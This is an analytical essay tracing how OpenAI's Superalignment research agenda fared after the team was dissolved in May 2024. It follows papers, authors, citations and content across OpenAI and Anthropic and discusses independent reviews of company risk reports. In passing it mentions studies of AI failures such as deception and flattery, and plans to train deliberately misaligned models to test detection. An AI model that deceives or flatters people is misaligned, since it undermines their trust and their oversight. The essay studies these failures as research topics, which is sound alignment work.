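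Confidentiality terms limit what people can reveal after leaving. A researcher might be free to say that she disagreed with her employer but not that her old project is now part of its main product. Fear of retaliation can also keep people silent. *OpenAI Employees Warn of a Culture of Risk and Retaliation* (Knight, 2024) covers an open letter in which current and former staff of OpenAI and other AI companies asked for whistleblower protections. Analysts should therefore not treat a former employee's refusal to discuss an agenda as a sign that it continued or ended.

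Outside reviewers can check some of what companies claim. METR (2026) concluded that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, the company's survey of how its staff used models had a small sample and provided little evidence about the overall risk. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

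The terms of these reviews vary, so an analyst should note them for each one. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, but made no redactions. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report noted.

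Future reviews may come with tighter conditions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September 2026 that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed editorial independence. But both companies have sought significant control over publication, according to people who spoke to Reuters for *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). One proposal would bar evaluators from working inside two laboratories at the same time. That would protect trade secrets, but it would also exclude the people best placed to compare a research agenda at the laboratory where it began with the same agenda at a laboratory that adopted it.

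An ordinary analyst has to rely on interviews, and the best questions have answers that somebody else can confirm, such as who works on the problem now, when the last experiment ran, and which model the team used. It helps to ask people who stayed and people who left the same questions. If Alder's managers and Ines, who now competes with them, both say that the work continues, their agreement is stronger evidence than either statement alone. The analyst still has to ask how Ines knows, because she may only be repeating what Alder's managers told her.

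## A worked case: OpenAI's Superalignment research before and after May 2024

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It put its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike, in charge, gave the team four years, and promised it 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by then (*Introducing Superalignment*, 2023). Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work later told Fortune (2024) that it never received anything close to that share.

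Sutskever and Leike resigned within days of each other in May 2024. On May 17, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had dissolved the team and would fold it into its wider research, according to Goldman and Kahn (2024), in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*. On May 28, the date given in PYMNTS's *Former OpenAI Safety Head Jan Leike Joins Anthropic*, Leike announced a move to Anthropic to "continue the superalignment mission" with a new team. The post, which Lazzaro (2024) quotes in *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages*, names three lines of work:

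- **Scalable oversight** uses AI systems to help people judge the output of other AI systems.
- **Weak-to-strong generalization** studies what a strong model learns from a weaker supervisor, and whether it can end up better than that supervisor.
- **Automated alignment research** has AI systems do alignment research themselves. OpenAI's team had made a roughly human-level automated researcher its main goal.

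Lazzaro thought the new job sounded almost identical to the old one. But the post describes a plan, and it leaves out interpretability, which a group on the OpenAI team studied. Finding out what happened to each line of work requires looking at the papers.

### The team's papers

Four papers came out under the team's name, each from a different group within it.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a small model as a stand-in for human supervisors and trained a much larger one on its answers, mistakes included. They measured success by the *performance gap recovered*:

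(student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

The student is the strong model trained on the weak model's answers, and the ceiling is the same strong model trained on correct answers. If the supervisor scores 60 percent, the student 75 percent and the ceiling 90 percent, the student has recovered half of the 30-point gap between supervisor and ceiling. When GPT-4 learned from a much weaker supervisor at the level of GPT-2, it typically recovered about half of the gap on language tasks. Adding a training term that encouraged confident answers raised this to nearly 80 percent. Results were much poorer on predicting which answers people prefer, the task closest to ChatGPT's own training.

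*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) is an interpretability paper. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild another model's internal activity from a few active units at a time, in the hope that each unit will stand for something people can recognize. Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million units on GPT-4's internal activity.

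In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained models to point out errors in code written by other models. On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred the models' critiques to human ones 63 percent of the time. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a large model to write math solutions that a small model could check, and found that people could check the solutions more easily too.

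| Paper | Posted | Group within the team | Authors | Authors marked as having left OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak-to-Strong Generalization | December 2023 | Generalization | 12 | None |
| Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders | June 2024 | Interpretability | 9 | None |
| LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs | Mid-2024 | Scalable oversight | 6 | Leike |
| Prover-Verifier Games | July 2024 | Games | 6 | Edwards, Leike, Burda |

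The weak-to-strong and autoencoder papers are the seed papers. The autoencoder paper appeared the month after the team was dissolved, so a strict date rule would exclude it and leave the agenda without interpretability work. It is reasonable to include it because the team could hardly have done a project of that size in the few weeks after May 17.

The two seed papers don't cover everything the team planned. The 2023 announcement also listed automating the search for bad behavior and deliberately training misaligned models to see whether the team's tests would catch them, and the evidence below doesn't cover either plan.

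### Papers by date

Four later studies share at least one author with a seed paper and bear on its subject:

- **June 2025, Anthropic.** Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, trained models on labels that the models had produced themselves.
- **November 2025, OpenAI.** Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained models in which most of the internal connections are zero, so that people can trace how they reach an answer.
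- **April 2026, Anthropic.** Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, had AI agents look for better ways of training a strong model under a weaker one's supervision.
- **August 2026, Anthropic.** Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents invent training methods against ten known failures, including deception and flattery.

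This is a short list assembled by hand, and a systematic search would probably lengthen it. OpenAI also posts research on its own alignment blog, so it may have published relevant work that the list is missing. Even with so few papers, the count depends heavily on the period chosen. The table adds the three OpenAI papers from the summer of 2024 to the four later studies.

| Period counted | OpenAI | Anthropic |
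|---|---|---|
| First 12 months after the dissolution | 3 | 0 |
| Everything since the dissolution | 4 | 3 |
| Everything since November 2024 (six-month lag) | 1 | 3 |
| Everything since May 2025 (twelve-month lag) | 1 | 3 |

The team had one paper in the set before the dissolution and three after it, but all three were left over from earlier work. An analyst who stopped counting after a year would have wrongly concluded that the agenda had stayed at OpenAI and was thriving. With either lag applied, the balance favors Anthropic.

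The choice of sources also affects the count. The April 2026 study appeared on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, so a search limited to arXiv would miss the only Anthropic study in the set with "weak-to-strong" in its title. The August study could be counted twice because it has both a paper and a blog version with a slightly different title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

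### Where the authors went

Of the 12 people who wrote the weak-to-strong paper, Leike, Collin Burns and Jan Hendrik Kirchner later appear on Anthropic papers. Leo Gao and Bowen Baker co-wrote the November 2025 paper at OpenAI. Sutskever later co-founded the start-up Safe Superintelligence. The later studies don't show where the other six went, so on this evidence Anthropic could have hired from three to nine of the 12, or 25 to 75 percent. Staff pages and personal sites would narrow that range. They might also show that some of the six had left OpenAI before May 2024, which would take them off the roster.

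Matching people by surname and first initial would have merged three researchers into one "Y. Chen", who would seem to have moved from OpenAI to Anthropic and ended up leading a project there. Yining Chen co-wrote the weak-to-strong and prover-verifier papers at OpenAI. Yanda Chen co-wrote Anthropic's June 2025 study, and Chen Yueh-Han, whose family name comes first, is the first author of the August 2026 study. Matching by full name would instead split one researcher into two, "Jeff Wu" on one seed paper and "Jeffrey Wu" on the other.

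The affiliations are unreliable too. The autoencoder paper lists Leike and Sutskever under OpenAI without noting that they had left the month before, but two papers from about the same time mark Leike's contribution as "Work done while at OpenAI". The prover-verifier paper has no such note for Kirchner, who may still have been at OpenAI that July. The papers alone show only that Kirchner moved sometime between July 2024 and April 2026.

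Leike signed all four of the team's papers, and nobody else did. That makes Leike look like the center of the whole agenda, but the contribution statement in the autoencoder paper gives a different picture of the interpretability work:

- Gao wrote the training code and ran most of the experiments.
- Wu managed the core researchers.
- Leike and Sutskever "managed and led the Superalignment team".

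Leike's move is therefore poor evidence that the interpretability work moved. None of that paper's hands-on researchers appears on any of the three Anthropic studies. The statement also credits someone called Cathy, who is not on the author list, with helping look for features relevant to safety.

The weak-to-strong paper has 12 authors, who form 66 pairs. Only three of those pairs, or under 5 percent, wrote together again in the later studies, although five of the 12 people are still active in the set. Leike wrote with Burns and with Kirchner at Anthropic, and Gao wrote with Baker at OpenAI. The long author list exaggerates the loss, because many of the 66 pairs may never have worked closely. Still, it would be wrong to say that the team as a whole had moved to Anthropic.

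Jiaxin Wen appears most often on the Anthropic side but is not on any of the four Superalignment papers. Wen is first author of the June 2025 and April 2026 studies and second author of the August 2026 one. Tracking only the people on the roster would miss Wen.

### Which papers cite the seeds

Citations are least informative for the first few months after May 2024. Kirchner and colleagues (2024) cite the weak-to-strong paper when discussing whether training on problems with known answers could carry over to problems without them. But Kirchner, Yining Chen and Leike co-wrote both papers, so this is a self-citation in a paper left over from the team's earlier work.

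The critic paper cites neither seed paper, even though it comes from the same team. McAleese and colleagues name a 2022 paper on models that criticize their own output as their closest predecessor. Leike was the last author of that earlier paper, which appeared a year before the Superalignment team existed. Tracing citations forward from the two seed papers would therefore miss one of the team's groups, whose research began earlier and has a separate citation history.

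At OpenAI, Gao and colleagues (2025) begin by discussing the existing approach, which first learns a representation in which a model's activity is sparse. They credit it to two papers by other researchers and do not mention the autoencoder paper in their introduction, although Gao was the first author of that paper too. An analyst who judged lineage only by how authors introduce their work would see little connection between Gao's two papers.

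Chen and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic credit the idea of automating alignment research to Leike and Sutskever's 2023 announcement and to the April 2026 study. The reference to the announcement is the most explicit link in the set between Anthropic's work and the Superalignment team, but a citation index limited to scholarly papers would probably miss it because the announcement is a company web page.

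Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the April study for general readers, explains weak-to-strong training and the performance gap recovered without mentioning OpenAI or the 2023 paper. The omission is unsurprising in company publicity, but someone looking for the agenda's history on Anthropic's website could easily take the idea for Anthropic's own.

Other researchers had taken up the weak-to-strong problem by the time the team broke up. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) appeared that month. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), which proposes letting the strong model decide when it needs weak labels, cites at least seven more papers on the subject. One extends the work to models that process images. Another uses debate between AI systems to improve the weak supervision, combining two lines of work that separate groups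 at OpenAI had pursued. Most of these papers seem to come from people who were never on the team. The interest began no later than the departures, so the break-up can't explain it. There is also no similar agenda with an intact team to show how fast the interest would have grown without the break-up.

Newer papers also draw on OpenAI's later work. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) uses a weight-sparse model of the kind OpenAI released to test whether people can explain its connections one at a time, and *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) cites the same OpenAI work. By July, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) had cited Anthropic's April study.

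Anthropic was also working on several of these subjects before Leike arrived. McAleese and colleagues cite an Anthropic progress report on debate from the fall of 2023 and a 2022 paper on measuring scalable oversight whose authors include Dario Amodei. Gao and colleagues (2024) took their baseline autoencoder from a 2023 paper by Anthropic's interpretability researchers. Any rise in Anthropic's output on oversight or autoencoders after May 2024 might therefore have had nothing to do with the people who came from OpenAI. The same caution applied to the inventors whose future employers were already citing them before they moved.

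### Which papers pursue the same problem

The four coding questions give a clearer comparison. One reader, who knew where each paper came from, assigned the codes below, so they lack the safeguards of blind coding by two people. The codes compare the Anthropic studies with the weak-to-strong paper, and the OpenAI paper with the autoencoder paper.

| Later study | Problem | Method | Data | Success measure |
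|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June 2025 | Same | Different | Different | Similar |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Same | Same | Different | Same |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | Different | Different | Different | Different |
| OpenAI, November 2025 | Same | Different | Different | Different |

If a continuation has to match on both problem and method, only the April 2026 study qualifies. In it, a weak model trains a strong one, and the researchers score the result by the performance gap recovered. Two Anthropic researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23 percent of the gap between two small public models. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, working in parallel, raised this to 97 percent in five more days. The best method carried over well to math (94 percent) and less well to coding (47 percent). It made no statistically significant difference when the researchers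 tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production system.

The name of this research changed slightly, and so did its category. In 2023, OpenAI treated oversight and generalization as separate lines of work, and Burns and colleagues contrasted their approach with scalable oversight, which improves the human supervision itself. Anthropic's 2026 summary uses "scalable oversight" for the whole problem of aligning smarter-than-human models and includes weak-to-strong training in it. An analyst who counted papers by label would conclude that Anthropic's scalable oversight work had grown and its generalization work had not, though both impressions would come from how a single study was labeled.

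The June 2025 study (Wen et al., 2025) is a harder case. It starts from the same problem, that people can't supervise models with superhuman abilities well, but drops the weak supervisor. Its algorithm searches for mutually consistent labels that the model can predict from one another, then trains the model on them. Wen and colleagues compare the result with training on correct labels, much as the 2023 paper compares its student with a ceiling.

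This idea may have come from the team's work at OpenAI or from Burns's earlier research. The weak-to-strong paper had suggested looking for answers that are consistent or have other properties researchers could measure without knowing the truth, so Burns and Leike may have been carrying out the next study in that plan. But Burns had already written a 2022 paper with three other people, before the OpenAI team existed, on finding, without supervision, what a language model knows. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a follow-up from MATS and Anthropic, discusses the 2022 and 2025 methods as members of the same family. The agenda that reached Anthropic may therefore be partly one that Burns had brought to OpenAI.

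The August 2026 study, like its April predecessor, uses teams of AI agents to propose and test training methods, but it applies them to a different problem. Chen and colleagues (2026) chose failures that public benchmarks can already measure, and contrast them with tasks that are hard to supervise, such as scalable oversight, which is the kind of task the weak-to-strong paper addressed. Like the weak-to-strong score, theirs gives the share of a gap that a method closes, but their gap runs from the untrained model to a perfect score. The study is a weak candidate for a continuation of the weak-to-strong agenda and fits much better as a continuation of automated alignment research.

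OpenAI researchers tried to make the workings of language models understandable in both the autoencoder paper and the 2025 paper. Gao and colleagues (2024) trained a second network to interpret a language model's activity without changing the model itself. Gao and colleagues (2025) instead trained new models in which as few as one connection in a thousand is active. On a set of simple coding tasks, the part of the model needed for each task was about 16 times smaller than in an ordinary model of similar ability. They write that earlier approaches abstract away computations that people only partly understand, so the change of method seems deliberate.

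Yet the technical vocabulary changed less than the codes did. The 2024 contribution statement credits Gao with "some early explorations into circuit sparsity", and OpenAI released the 2025 code in a repository called circuit_sparsity. To connect the new models to ordinary ones, the 2025 team used components that they say can be viewed as sparse autoencoders. These components use a variant of the 2024 rule that keeps only the most active units. The method therefore changed if it is defined as "sparse autoencoders", but not if it is defined as "use sparsity to make models readable". The strict verdict would also change if one other OpenAI paper from after November 2024 relied mainly on sparse autoencoders.

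### Signs of internal use

Some of the papers show work inside the companies. Wen and colleagues (2025) used their method to train a scoring model, which they then used to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. This is a better sign that Anthropic was pursuing the idea seriously than Leike's announcement, since it required considerable effort and access to the company's own models.

OpenAI's critic work was close to the product from the start. McAleese and colleagues drew nearly all of their data from the process used to train ChatGPT. When a critic flagged a problem in a training example that a first reviewer had rated flawless, contractors agreed in 24 percent of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Like training on human feedback, OpenAI's critics could have disappeared from view because they worked. The company's reorganizations in 2026 don't make it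 easier for outsiders to find out who is responsible for them.

### The evidence side by side

The table divides the agenda into four strands. "Open" means that the papers discussed above don't settle the matter.

| Strand | Papers since November 2024 | Authors | Citations | Content | Statements and internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak-to-strong generalization | Anthropic: June 2025, April 2026. OpenAI: open | Burns, Kirchner and Leike at Anthropic | Many by outsiders; Anthropic's summary does not name the 2023 paper | April study matches on problem and method; June study on problem only | Leike named it; Anthropic tried methods on its own models |
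| Scalable oversight | Anthropic: April 2026, but only under its broader definition. OpenAI: open | Leike and Kirchner at Anthropic | Critic paper cites neither seed | Open | Leike named it; OpenAI tested critics on ChatGPT training data |
| Interpretability | OpenAI: November 2025 | Gao and Baker at OpenAI | 2025 introduction does not cite the 2024 paper; other researchers build on the 2025 one | Same problem, new method | Leike did not name it |
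| Automated alignment research | Anthropic: April and August 2026. OpenAI: open | Kirchner on both studies, Leike on one | August study cites the 2023 announcement | Same goal; no early paper to compare | Leike named it; OpenAI's stated goal in 2023 |

The kinds of evidence agree most on weak-to-strong generalization, which moved to Anthropic and to outside researchers. They disagree most on interpretability, where author lists show continuity at OpenAI, content coding shows a change of method, and the citations in the 2025 introduction show almost nothing.

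The four early papers offer no useful baseline for automated alignment research, because none of them had AI systems do research. Automated alignment research was the team's main goal in 2023, but it had produced no paper in the set by the time OpenAI dissolved the team. Only a plan therefore continued at Anthropic, and it can be traced only through the announcement, Leike's post and the people involved. If a paper is the minimum evidence that an agenda exists, this line of work would not count as having continued, even though it has the clearest public statement of continuity.

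The scalable oversight row is the weakest in the table. Leike and Kirchner worked on scalable oversight at OpenAI and later joined Anthropic, but neither company has a later paper in the set on critic training or prover-verifier games. Of the critic paper's six authors, only Leike had a mark showing that he had left OpenAI, so most of the knowledge may have stayed there. Looking up what the other five did next would be the easiest way to improve the table.

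### Removing one author or one paper

With so few studies, most conclusions depend on one or two people. The table shows how many of the four later studies remain after removing those a given person authored.

| Person removed | Anthropic studies left, out of 3 | OpenAI papers left, out of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Leike | 1 | 1 |
| Burns | 2 | 1 |
| Kirchner | 1 | 1 |
| Gao | 3 | 0 |
| Baker | 3 | 0 |
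| Wen | 0 | 1 |

Excluding Leike removes his statement and two of the three Anthropic studies, leaving only the August 2026 study, which is the furthest from the seed paper. The statement and those two studies are not independent signs that the agenda moved, because they all involve him.

The looser test, which removes only papers that a person led, gives nearly the opposite result for Anthropic. No one who came from OpenAI is first author of any of its three studies, so the test keeps all three. Leike is last author of two and Kirchner of the third, which suggests that the newcomers chose or shaped the problems while others, above all Wen, did much of the work. Honorary authorship would produce the same pattern, and the author lists can't rule it out.

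At OpenAI, Gao was the first author of both interpretability papers, so removing Gao ends the strand under either test. But Gao also ran most of the experiments in 2024, so the work already depended on Gao before the team broke up. Gao stayed at OpenAI when others left.

Removing a single paper can also change the findings. Without the April 2026 study, no paper in the set matches the weak-to-strong paper on both problem and method, so under the strict rule neither company would count as having continued it. Without the November 2025 paper, the table would show nothing from OpenAI after the summer of 2024. Interest from other researchers is the only finding that doesn't depend on any one author or paper, since at least nine papers on weak-to-strong training appeared between May 2024 and November 2025.
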